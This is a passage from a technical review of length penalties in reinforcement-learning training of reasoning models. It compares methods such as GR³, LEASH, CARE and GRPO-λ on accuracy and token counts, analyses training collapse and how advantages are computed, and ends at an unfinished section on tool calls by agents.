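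Much depends on the target length. Hu and colleagues calculate the length at which success is most likely, assuming that the lengths of all rollouts and the lengths of correct ones each follow a bell curve. If all rollouts average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, the target is 4,200. They tested the assumption on olympiad problems with 64 answers each. The lengths passed one standard test for a bell curve on 63% of the problems and a stricter one on 20%. During training, the method estimates the curves from only eight rollouts per prompt. When the lengths of correct rollouts vary more than those of all rollouts, the formula has no peak, and the method sets the target to the length of the shortest rollout in the group, even if correct answers tend to be longer.

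Averaged over MATH500, the 2025 AIME and another competition set, SmartThinker cut tokens by 36–48% and raised accuracy slightly for all three starting models.

| Starting model | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 60.7%, 61.9% | 9,980, 5,169 |
| 4 billion parameters | 88.5%, 89.0% | 13,040, 7,747 |
| 7 billion parameters | 73.1%, 74.5% | 8,463, 5,382 |

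The comparison lacks a run of RL on correctness alone, so it may miss harm done by the penalty. Hu and colleagues also tried a fixed coefficient of 0.001 per excess token at the smallest size, and accuracy fell to 57.5% with 3,644 tokens. With this coefficient, a correct answer 1,000 tokens over the target scores the same as a wrong one, and a correct answer 2,000 tokens over scores −1. The test shows that a very large fixed coefficient does harm, but not whether a moderate one would have matched the adjustable version.

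### Adding and multiplying under group normalization

Li and colleagues work out what happens to additive and multiplicative rewards once GRPO has subtracted the mean. Let R be the task reward, S a length score that is higher for shorter rollouts, and μ the group mean of each. With R + λS, the part of the advantage above the division sign is

(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

The length term has the same weight for every rollout, right or wrong, so a model can improve its advantage by being brief without being correct. With the product R × S, it is

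R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − covariance of R and S

Here the task reward multiplies the length term. A wrong answer (R = 0) gains nothing from being short, and an answer that earns a fifth of the full task reward has its length term scaled to a fifth. The covariance is the same for every rollout in the group, so it doesn't affect their order.

Multiplication doesn't prevent the cancellation, though. If every rollout has R = 1, the product reduces to S − μ_S, and dividing by the standard deviation of S restores the penalty's full pressure. GR³'s coefficient λ doesn't cancel exactly, because it enters through the fraction 1/(1 + λ × length / average length), but as λ approaches zero the advantages approach the same −(ℓ − ℓ̄)/σ. This is why Li and colleagues need to drop all-correct groups as well.

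They also accept that some long correct answers will have negative advantages. Their rule for choosing λ requires only that a fully correct answer of average length score at least the group's mean. They try several coefficients early in training and keep the largest that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of cases, which is 0.33 for mathematics. Every run in the sweep below started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

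| GR³ coefficient | 2024 AIME | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |
| 0.2 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% | 2,838 |
| 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| 1 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |

As the coefficient rises in this sweep, length falls steadily, while accuracy holds steady up to 0.33 and then drops, as a designer would expect. With Arora and Zanette's reward, by contrast, a twentyfold change in λ changed the length of MATH500 answers by 6%. The two rewards also differ in other ways, so dropping the all-correct groups may not explain the whole contrast.

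With a 7-billion-parameter model, GR³ scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME using 7,923 tokens, while plain GRPO scored 57.1% using 11,079. Li and colleagues suggest that long rollouts spread the reward over many tokens that contributed little, so the model learns the decisive steps faster from shorter ones. That is plausible, but the accuracy gain didn't carry over to programming at this size. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, GR³ scored 41.6% using 7,504 tokens and plain GRPO scored 42.4% using 10,956.

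GR³ also helped with chat, where reward models tend to score long replies higher. Plain GRPO doubled the length of an 8-billion-parameter model's replies on one chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. GR³ reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. The penalty coefficient was 0.00133 for chat, about 250 times smaller than for mathematics, presumably because two decent replies differ far less in reward than a right and a wrong answer. When Li and colleagues applied the penalty only above a fixed quality threshold, every threshold they tried did worse than plain GRPO and produced replies shorter than the original model's.

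### Two stages of training, and collapse

*Length collapse* is a training failure in which reasoning shrinks rapidly and accuracy falls with it. A healthy run can look much the same at first. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used about 200,000 GPU hours to study how runs with length penalties develop, mostly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO on mathematics. Their main reward gave a score of 1 only to correct answers within 4,000 tokens, although the model could write up to 16,000.

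Training went through two stages. In the first, average response length fell from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also fell. In the second, length levelled off, entropy rose again, and accuracy recovered as the model learned to work within the shorter length. A developer who stops training after the first stage will therefore overestimate the penalty's harm. The shopping-search predictor showed the opposite pattern. It looked fine partway through training and lost its reasoning later, so whether stopping early overstates or understates the harm depends on the reward.

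The same two stages appeared with Kimi k1.5's reward, with the step bonus, and with a variant of the step bonus that also pays for long wrong answers in order to encourage exploration. What happened to accuracy depended on how many tokens the test allowed. Wu and colleagues tested every model with caps of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens:

- With a 2,000-token cap, Kimi k1.5's reward did best, since it pushed the model hardest to finish in time.
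- With a 32,000-token cap, accuracy under Kimi k1.5's reward stagnated or collapsed. Under the step bonus it dipped in the first stage and then recovered.

The tight cap rewards brevity, which does harm when the user has tokens to spare, so a test at only one cap can rank two methods in the wrong order. All these models trained only on mathematics, but their answers to LiveCodeBench problems also became shorter, and nobody had tested whether brevity was safe for that kind of task.

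Training collapsed when Wu and colleagues used only hard prompts, defined as those the starting model solved in at most four of eight attempts. Entropy rose sharply and response length fell too early. Accuracy became unstable on almost all the benchmarks and dropped markedly on some, including a set of olympiad problems. Training only on the easier prompts was stable, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME matched or slightly exceeded that of training on the full set.

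Their explanation is that when correct answers are rare, the length penalty on wrong ones dominates. That can't be quite right for truncation, which scores a wrong answer 0 at any length. The way advantages are calculated within a group seems to explain the effect more exactly. If a hard prompt produces one correct answer of 3,000 tokens, three correct answers of more than 4,000, and four long wrong ones, only the first scores 1. It gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training discourages three correct solutions along with the wrong ones. On an easy prompt with seven successes in eight, each success gets only +0.38. One lucky short answer to a hard prompt therefore gets seven times the advantage of a routine success. Wu and colleagues also mention this amplification.

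One of their examples asks for the area of the region within distance 1 of a line segment of length 5, rounded to an integer. The region is a 5-by-2 rectangle with a half-circle at each end, so its area is 10 + π, or about 13. The model trained on easy prompts worked this out and checked it. The collapsed model, trained on hard prompts, wrote a few tidy paragraphs, counted only the two half-circles, and answered 3. It also skipped its check on a simpler question about the volume of a cone but answered correctly, so a test made of such questions would have missed the change.

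More rollouts per prompt also made training steadier. Increasing them from 8 to 24 sped up the first stage and improved recovery on most of the mathematics benchmarks, but made little difference to code. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts barely changed, so the extra rollouts seem to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without helping it solve new ones.

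### Leaving rollouts out of the update

Wrong and overlong rollouts both score 0 under truncation, so Wu and colleagues tested their roles separately by *masking* some of them, which stops those rollouts from affecting the update. They used 24 rollouts per prompt and a target of 4,000 tokens.

| Rollouts masked | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stable training, with shorter answers |
| All wrong answers | Entropy exploded after 400 steps and length collapsed |
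| Overlong correct answers and short wrong ones | Much the same collapse |
| Overlong correct answers only | Higher accuracy than with no masking, and longer answers |
| Everything overlong | After 200 steps the model began to write overlong answers, nearly all of them wrong, but it did not collapse |
| None, but generation stops at 4,000 tokens | The best balance of accuracy and length |

Both collapses happen because the update contains no short wrong answers, which are the only evidence that brevity alone isn't enough to earn the reward. If all wrong answers are masked, the remaining rollouts are correct ones that score 1 if short and 0 if long, so the model can learn only to be short. If overlong successes and short failures are masked, every short rollout in the update is right and every long one is wrong, so the reward doesn't distinguish accuracy from brevity.

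Masking overlong successes removes the negative advantages on correct work, and accuracy rose as expected. Stopping generation at the target length gave an even better balance of accuracy and length. It shortens failures from about 6,000 tokens to about 4,000, which brings them closer in length to the successes and makes length a weaker predictor of reward.

Wu and colleagues then applied these lessons (easy prompts, 24 rollouts, and generation stopped at or near the target) to six Qwen3 models and tested the models on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME.

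| Model | Average accuracy before and after | At least one of eight correct, before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.3%, 24.6% | 26.7%, 36.7% | 14,900, 8,900 |
| 1.7B | 35.0%, 38.8% | 60.0%, 60.0% | 17,700, 11,200 |
| 4B Instruct | 45.4%, 46.7% | 66.7%, 70.0% | 9,100, 4,800 |
| 4B Thinking | 75.8%, 76.3% | 90.0%, 86.7% | 20,900, 16,000 |
| 8B | 65.8%, 67.1% | 86.7%, 83.3% | 17,900, 12,800 |
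| 30B Instruct | 60.8%, 60.8% | 83.3%, 76.7% | 6,900, 5,100 |

Average accuracy stayed the same or rose in every case, but three of the four largest gains in the table belong to the smallest models. In the last three rows, the model solved fewer different problems in eight attempts. These losses are only one or two problems each, so they could be chance. They could also mean that the model has become more consistent on familiar problems but does fewer of the long searches that occasionally solved a hard one.

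### Is the penalty or the optimizer to blame?

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that length penalties have reduced accuracy because of poor optimization, not because the penalties are crude. They kept plain truncation at 4,000 tokens, trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and changed the algorithm in three steps.

The first change was to divide by the batch's standard deviation. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept falling under standard GRPO. With batch normalization, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around three points higher at about the same length.

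The second concerned *clipping*, a rule that stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has changed by more than a set factor. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which begin a check or a new approach. These words start out improbable, so even a small absolute increase exceeds the factor. Raising the limit on increases let the model learn from these words, and entropy no longer collapsed.

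The third was to discard prompts on which all 16 rollouts scored the same and draw new ones until the batch was full. Early in training, nearly half of all prompts had no rollout that was both correct and within the limit. Later, every rollout was both on about 40% of prompts. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half of what the limit allowed. Liu, Dong and colleagues think that the easy prompts dominated the batch and taught the model to be too brief. But under their formula, when a prompt's rollouts all score 1, each gets an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. The step more likely helped because it filled the batch with prompts the model could learn from, including harder ones that need longer answers.

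With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 55.4% before training. Its average response length over five benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. The batch-normalization test is good evidence for the claim because accuracy rose while the penalty stayed the same.

The evidence is weaker for the further claim that the form of the penalty only moves a model along a fixed trade-off between accuracy and length. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran their recipe with truncation, L1-Max, the step bonus and a cosine-shaped penalty, and found that none beat the others on both accuracy and length. All four are built around a target length, and the comparison leaves out flat subtraction and Kimi k1.5's reward, the forms most likely to reward quick failures. Wu and colleagues held the algorithm fixed and found that the choice of reward determined whether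 accuracy recovered at 32,000 tokens. Their runs already used a raised clipping limit, so raising the limit doesn't by itself prevent collapse on hard prompts. Batch normalization might not prevent it either, because if every prompt in the batch has one success in eight, the batch's standard deviation equals each group's, and the lucky short answer still gets an advantage of +2.65.

A rival explanation is that the harm comes from penalizing wrong answers for their length. Wu and colleagues' result for Kimi k1.5's reward fits this, but such penalties can't be the only cause, since Arora and Zanette's reward did badly without them. A designer can safely stop penalizing wrong answers for their length, but the masking experiments show that those answers must stay in the update and score 0.

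Adding correctness and length scores into one reward was not itself the cause of the harm in Li and colleagues' tests. The additive rewards that did harm also gave wrong answers credit for being short. When the length penalty applies only to correct answers, adding and multiplying give the same scores on right-or-wrong tasks.

Normalizing correctness and length separately before adding them, with weight λ on length, would change more. In an all-correct group, the length part of the advantage would be proportional to λ, so λ would no longer cancel out. In the group of eight, the long correct rollout would get 0.38 for being correct and −2.45λ for its length relative to the other correct answers. Its total advantage would turn negative above λ = 0.154, close to the threshold of 1/7 for the combined reward. Like every relative score, separate normalization can also give a difference of ten tokens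 as much weight as one of nine thousand.

### What a better optimizer cannot repair

An optimizer can only bring the model closer to the policy that earns the most reward. If that policy guesses, or skips work that the checker doesn't grade, a better optimizer will reach it sooner. If responses are truncated at 4,000 tokens, the model earns no reward on a problem that takes 10,000 tokens to solve, however the algorithm computes advantages. Discarding prompts whose responses all earn zero reward removes such problems from training without teaching the model to solve them.

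Li and colleagues' tests of the published DLER model suggest this matters. Both groups tested 7-billion-parameter models on the 2024 AIME with a cap of about 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy in Liu, Dong and colleagues' test | Accuracy in Li and colleagues' test | Tokens in Li and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 52.4% | 13,213 |
| DLER | 55.6% | 49.5% | 3,272 |
| Plain GRPO | – | 57.1% | 11,079 |
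| GR³ | – | 60.1% | 7,923 |

The two tests disagree by six points about the same DLER model, which is more than random variation should produce, so the set-ups must have differed. In Li and colleagues' test, DLER scored 7.6 points below RL without a penalty. On MATH500, it used a third of the tokens and scored 93.2%, compared with 92.1% for plain GRPO. So the loss appears on problems that need longer reasoning. Li and colleagues are promoting a rival method, and their runs differed from DLER's in more than the penalty, since they limited each rollout to 16,384 tokens and used smaller batches over more steps.

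A second case comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues, who applied the recipe, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, to an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model whose AIME answers averaged 9,899 tokens. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the loss to public training problems that are too easy for so strong a model. The limit explains the loss at least as well, and training on the same problems without it would distinguish between the two explanations. They recovered the lost accuracy by taking the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them down, and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its answers averaged 5,013 tokens, up from 3,867 before the merge, as one would expect if some problems had needed the extra space.

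Liu, Dong and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that short answers allow more attempts. On one GPU, their 7-billion-parameter model took 85 seconds to produce 256 answers to an AIME problem, and at least one of the 256 was correct on 83.3% of the problems. The original model took 221 seconds to reach the same figure with 16 answers. This is an advantage for users who can recognize a correct answer among the 256, for example by running a program against its tests, but users who must rely on a single answer get only the accuracy of one attempt.

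## Varying the penalty with difficulty and with progress in training

Even with a better optimizer, the same penalty still applies to every task. In the earlier worked examples, a penalty that barely affected the easy task removed most of the successes on the hard one. The right penalty also changes as the model learns.

A lower length penalty on hard tasks isn't automatically more efficient. Suppose the penalty per thousand tokens is 0.05 on the easy task from those examples and 0.01 on the hard one. One attempt at each then takes 20,900 tokens and gives 1.450 correct answers on average. A single penalty of 0.0116 uses the same number of tokens and gives 1.473. If all correct answers are equally valuable, one well-chosen penalty gets the most of them for a given number of tokens. The reason to vary the penalty is mainly to help the model learn, since a model that gives up early on hard tasks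 gets no practice at the long attempts that could make them easy.

### Switching the penalty on by success rate

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with Arora and Zanette's reward at λ = 0.2. Accuracy began to fall after 40 steps. Their remedy, GRPO-λ, ranks the groups in each batch by the share of correct rollouts. The top fifth get the length penalty, and the rest score 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The λ in the method's name is this fraction of groups. They write α for the coefficient.)

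| Training | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | 2024 AIME | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 74.1% | 15,326 |
| Plain GRPO | 82.3% | 72.7% | 15,154 |
| Penalty on every group, fewer steps | 81.9% | 71.9% | 9,266 |
| Penalty on every group, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 32.1% | 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 74.4% | 8,714 |

The switch seems to work by applying the length penalty to fewer groups, not by weakening it. The top fifth will often consist of groups in which every rollout is correct. In those groups the penalty coefficient cancels, so the pressure to be brief is as strong as before, but the other four fifths of the batch are rewarded only for accuracy. This fits two observations that Dai and colleagues report without figures: accuracy is hard to maintain when the penalized fraction is too large, and reasoning collapses quickly when the training questions are too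 easy. Because the ranking is relative, GRPO-λ would also penalize length in groups that succeed only half the time if the batch contained very hard questions.

An absolute threshold avoids that. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, combine one with a prompt that ends by declaring the thinking finished. The model then answers directly unless it resumes reasoning on its own, which gives the method its name, Adaptive Self-Recovery Reasoning. The reward is

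correct − λ × excess length

The excess is the number of tokens beyond the shortest correct rollout in the group, divided by 2,048 and limited to between 0 and 1. (The paper's symbol for λ is α.) λ is zero when the group's success rate is below a threshold, then rises to 0.5 as the success rate approaches 100%. The main results use a threshold of 100%, so the penalty applies only when every rollout in the group is correct.

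They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with lower thresholds. The averages below cover four maths benchmarks.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.9% | 3,425 |
| 25% | 60.4% | 3,484 |
| 50% | 60.4% | 3,639 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 4,120 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 4,197 |
| Plain GRPO | 64.0% | 5,918 |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 100% recovers three of the four points lost relative to plain GRPO and keeps more than two thirds of the token savings. Some of the recovery may come from no longer penalizing long failed responses, which this reward otherwise does and a threshold of 100% prevents.

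The trained model adjusted its effort to the difficulty of the question. It resumed reasoning on 80.6% of AIME attempts but only 2.6% of GSM8K attempts. On GSM8K it scored 85.4% with 383 tokens per answer, while plain GRPO scored 87.2% with 1,764, so leaving out the reasoning lowered accuracy slightly even on easy questions.

A designer can also scale the penalty smoothly instead of switching it on or off. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates a problem's solve rate from several rollouts and penalizes length more heavily when that rate is high. He and colleagues, who developed a competing method, trained Qwen3 models with this penalty. Over three evaluation runs on four maths benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4%, compared with 59.2% for plain GRPO, and used almost the same number of tokens. The 4-billion-parameter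 model scored 55.4%, compared with 56.3%, and used 5% fewer tokens. Only the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, became slightly more accurate, and its answers became longer.

### Waiting until training is stable

The penalty can also depend on how training is going. Kimi k1.5's developers added their length reward only in a later stage, because it could harm early training. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the same reward from the start to train Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, and answers soon became very short and accuracy became unstable. But waiting until a later stage leaves the earlier rollouts long, and these are a large part of the cost of training.

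Their *lazy length penalty* keeps Kimi k1.5's relative score, from +0.5 down to −0.5, and lowers a rollout's score only under three conditions:

- The rollout is correct. Wrong rollouts get no length score and don't count when the method finds the shortest and longest lengths.
- The rollout exceeds the shortest correct one by more than a tolerance, which was 200 tokens for the puzzles.
- The accuracy of the current batch is no more than a set margin below the best batch so far. The margin was five percentage points for the puzzles.

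Suppose three correct rollouts take 400, 550 and 1,400 tokens. The first two score +0.5 and the third scores −0.5. If the third had taken 590 tokens, all three would have scored +0.5. The tolerance therefore removes the original score's continual incentive to shorten answers of nearly equal length.

On the puzzles, RL with the lazy penalty reached 93% accuracy, compared with 79% for RL on the task reward alone, and final answers averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. Rollouts were also 40% shorter on average over training. With Kimi k1.5's reward as a second stage, the model reached only 82% accuracy, with 763 tokens. The advantage was much smaller in mathematics. With the training recipe of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR model, average accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.0%, while final answers shrank from 3,072 tokens to 1,700.

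The condition on batch accuracy detects a drop in performance but not whether the model has learned the task. A model that has never scored above 5% always meets the condition, and so does one that is improving steadily from a low base. Yuan and colleagues found that the condition often switched the penalty off early in training, presumably because accuracy fluctuated from batch to batch. Averaging over the batch can also hide a loss on rare tasks. If the model stopped solving 5% of the prompts, accuracy would fall by at most five points, and the penalty would stay on.

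### Inferring difficulty

Ling and colleagues use the length of an answer as a sign of difficulty in their Powered Length Penalty, the reward of 1 + λ/length^γ described earlier. After training, the model wrote a separate thinking block in only 26 of 1,319 answers to the easy arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on the 2024 AIME. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can recognize questions simple enough to answer without thinking.

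The results say less about the shape of the penalty. Training used only GSM8K problems and cut rollouts off at 2,000 tokens, whereas the original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 12,816 tokens on AIME. The part of the curve that is supposed to protect long solutions therefore played no part in training, and any protection on hard questions came from how the habit carried over. With a larger coefficient, it carried over badly:

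| 7-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | MATH500 | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 92.4% | 54.7% |
| λ = 4 | 90.1% | 91.3% | 55.7% |
| λ = 8 | 91.9% | 88.5% | 50.7% |
| λ = 10 | 87.6% | 78.9% | 42.3% |

At λ = 8, the model did better on the training distribution than at λ = 4, but worse on all harder problems. Ling and colleagues also tried GRPO but abandoned it because answers shrank too fast. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also makes λ cancel.

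LASER-D, Liu and colleagues' extension of their step bonus, varies the target length instead of the size of the penalty. It sets shorter targets for easier questions and adjusts them as the model learns. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time within 4,000 tokens and 28% within 6,000, and a correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it meets the target. With a target of 4,000, stopping there earns 0.30 on average, while continuing to 6,000 earns 0.28. If the target rises to 6,000, continuing earns 0.42. Adjusting the target this way addresses the main weakness of a fixed one, which is that it can favor stopping even when continuing would produce more correct answers. Liu and colleagues trained five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the result they highlight, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by 5.3 points with 64% fewer tokens.

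### A target enforced by feedback

A designer who knows the length they can afford may find it easier to set a limit and let the training software find the price. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, treat this as a *constrained optimization* problem: maximize the average task reward, subject to the average length staying within a target. The standard method gives the constraint a price, λ, and adjusts it after every update:

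new λ = old λ + step size × (average length / target − 1)

Suppose the target is 4,000 tokens and the step size is 0.005. While answers average 8,000 tokens, λ rises by 0.005 per training step. If the average drops to 2,000, λ falls by 0.0025 per step until it reaches zero.

In LEASH, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The method subtracts λ times the fraction by which an answer exceeds the target length, but no score can fall below −1. Wrong answers are already at that floor, so in effect the penalty applies only to correct answers. Answers shorter than the target earn no bonus, because the designers worried that a bonus would encourage very short answers.

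The next table gives averages over four sets of competition problems. For the fixed penalties, λ stays at the starting value of the adjustable ones.

| Starting model | Target | λ | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | – | Original model | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| | 4,000 | Fixed at 0.1 | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| | 4,000 | Adjusted | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| 4 billion parameters | – | Original model | 75.5% | 19,553 |
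| | 12,000 | Fixed at 0.2 | 73.5% | 15,953 |
| | 12,000 | Adjusted | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| | 8,000 | Fixed at 0.2 | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| | 8,000 | Adjusted | 70.1% | 12,042 |

Adjusting λ clearly beat the fixed penalty in two of the three cases, though each comparison used only one fixed value. In the third, the two were almost the same, and both lost more than five points. A variant of LASER-D with a target of 4,096 tokens was slightly more accurate than LEASH in the same tests, at 34.6%, but used 7,366 tokens.

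The feedback rule adjusts λ based only on length. It keeps raising λ until the model meets the length limit or λ reaches its ceiling of 1, no matter how far accuracy falls, so the choice of limit still determines how much accuracy is lost. A designer who cares more about accuracy could instead minimize length subject to a floor on accuracy, so that λ would fall whenever accuracy dropped below the floor.

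Lowering λ also may not restore the lost reasoning. In the run with the smaller model, λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, but training answers settled near 2,000 tokens, half of what the target allowed. Once λ is zero, the model learns to think for longer only if longer attempts succeed more often, and it has to produce some first. LEASH also divides by each group's standard deviation, so if every rollout in a group is correct and some exceed the target, λ cancels. The rule can then remove the pressure to shorten on that group only by lowering λ all the way to zero.

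### Does a harder question need more thought?

Most rules that vary the length penalty with difficulty assume that accuracy depends on answer length. He et al. tested this assumption by sampling 64 answers to each GSM8K and MATH500 question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, accuracy peaked near the mean length of the correct answers. On the easiest and hardest questions, accuracy varied little with length. Two Gemma 4 models and a distilled Llama model showed broadly similar patterns, though less consistently.

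This doesn't prove that more thought is useless on the hardest questions. By definition, the model gets those right at most a quarter of the time, which leaves little room for accuracy to peak, and the analysis excluded questions with fewer than three correct answers in 64. The pattern also covers only the lengths the models already produce, so a question that needs an attempt ten times as long would look insensitive to length.

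Training with a fixed preference for either short or long answers caused problems. When the reward was correctness minus the share of the length limit used, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning collapsed after about 35 training steps, while the 8-billion-parameter model stayed fairly stable. When the reward added that share instead, answers grew until many hit the limit, and only 35–40% of the two models' rollouts reached a final answer. Much of the added text repeated earlier reasoning steps.

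He and colleagues therefore let each group of rollouts determine the sign. Their method, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), sorts the rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward is

correct + d × length / maximum length

where d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they are equal. In the four-rollout example from the background section, the shorter half contains the wrong 200-token answer and the correct 600-token one. The longer half also has one right and one wrong, so d is 0 and length doesn't count. If the 3,100-token answer had been correct, d would have been +1.

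When every rollout is correct, the two halves tie and there is no length term. CARE therefore avoids the problem of λ cancelling in all-correct groups, but it puts no direct pressure on length for questions the model always solves. When d isn't zero, the length term applies at full strength to wrong answers too. With d = +1, a wrong answer that fills the limit scores 1, about as much as a very short correct one.

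The estimate of d is also noisy. If the model solves a question half the time regardless of length, the two halves of a 16-rollout group still differ in accuracy 80% of the time, so CARE usually rewards either brevity or length for no reason. These errors favour brevity and length equally and should cancel over many groups, but they make training noisier. He and colleagues recalculated d from random samples of eight of the 16 rollouts. It matched the original in 93–95% of cases, which they consider stable, but this figure includes the many groups where d was zero. Where d was not zero, the smaller sample matched the full group only about three quarters of the time.

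The table compares CARE with plain GRPO on three sets of competition problems from 2025 and 2026 and on MATH500. Accuracy is averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Qwen3 model | Plain GRPO: accuracy, tokens | CARE: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 41.5%, 9,049 | 43.2%, 8,154 |
| 4B | 56.3%, 7,767 | 56.9%, 6,907 |
| 8B | 59.2%, 8,371 | 59.8%, 7,707 |

The gains are smaller than the 2.6, 2.6 and 1.0 points in the paper's main results, which come from a single evaluation run. The repeated runs evaluate the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would change if He and colleagues trained the models again.

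### Shorter and more accurate than what?

Several of these methods appear to make answers both shorter and more accurate, but the accuracy gain often depends on the baseline. The next table compares each trained model with its starting model and with a model trained by RL on the task reward alone.

| Method | Change from the starting model | Change from RL without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO-λ, 8B | +1.5 points, 47% fewer tokens | +1.1 points, 46% fewer tokens |
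| Adaptive Self-Recovery Reasoning, 1.5B | +6.7 points, 64% fewer | −1.2 points, 32% fewer |
| Adaptive Self-Recovery Reasoning, 7B | +1.5 points, 27% fewer | −0.3 points, 25% fewer |
| CARE, 4B | +3.9 points, 38% fewer | +0.7 points, 11% fewer |
| CARE, 8B | +6.5 points, 31% fewer | +0.6 points, 8% fewer |
| Lazy length penalty, 1.5B, mathematics | – | +0.8 points, 45% fewer |
| LEASH, 1.5B, target 4,000 | +0.8 points, 63% fewer | – |
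| LEASH, 4B, target 8,000 | −5.5 points, 38% fewer | – |

Differences in training explain much of the gap between the columns. Adaptive Self-Recovery Reasoning gained 6.7 points over the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, but plain GRPO gained more. LEASH and the Powered Length Penalty have no comparison with plain GRPO, so their gains could come from RL itself. Dai and colleagues emphasize an improvement of 1.48 points, but it is over a length-penalty run with fewer training steps.

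The baseline for the Powered Length Penalty is doubtful. Ling and colleagues report that GSM8K accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Zhang and colleagues measured the same starting model at 84.2%. In Ling and colleagues' main row of results for this model, the MATH500 score of 85.1% comes from a run with λ = 2, while the other two scores come from a run with λ = 5. The λ = 5 model scored 81.9% on MATH500, a point below the original model.

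He and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, and the original Qwen3 models averaged around 13,000 on AIME, so many of their attempts were probably cut off. Plain GRPO, with a limit of 6,144 tokens in training, had already shortened the 4-billion-parameter model's answers by 30%, which is most of CARE's headline reduction of 37%. In LEASH's tests, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 17.2% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions where random guessing would score 25%. It must have left many questions without a usable answer, so the rise to 22.7% after training isn't evidence of better reasoning.

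### When luck looks like ease

A rule that infers difficulty from the success rate can't tell whether the model understood the task. Take a task that the model solves half the time by luck or by a shortcut, such as a true-or-false question it answers by guessing. With eight rollouts, the chance of six or more successes is

(28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 14%

Suppose a model solves a task half the time and may need to think more. If the rule classes a task as easy when at least six of eight rollouts succeed, it will penalize length in about 14% of groups on this task. With 16 rollouts and the same three-quarters threshold, the figure falls to 4%. If all eight rollouts must be correct, it falls to 0.4%.

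The penalty does damage in such a group. Suppose the six successes are three lucky guesses of 100 tokens and three worked solutions of 3,000 tokens, and both failures are guesses. When only correctness counts, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.58. With a penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, applied only to correct answers, each lucky guess gets +0.92 and each worked solution gets +0.17, so the update reinforces a lucky guess more than five times as strongly as a worked solution.

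Using more rollouts reduces the role of luck but doesn't expose a shortcut that usually works. If a shortcut works 90% of the time, all eight rollouts succeed in 43% of groups, so even the strictest threshold will often penalize a careful method that would have succeeded 99% of the time. CARE partly protects against this by rewarding length when the longer half of the rollouts succeeds more often, but this works only while some rollouts still use the careful method.

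## Charging agents for tool calls and outside help

Lucky guesses cause more trouble when the model is an *agent*, which can search the web, run programs or put questions to another model. In the earlier examples, the model reduced its penalty by thinking less. An agent can also reduce it by answering without looking up information it lacks, and more thinking seldom supplies a fact the model never learned. If the agent guesses right, the call it skipped looks unnecessary.

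### Why charge for calls at all

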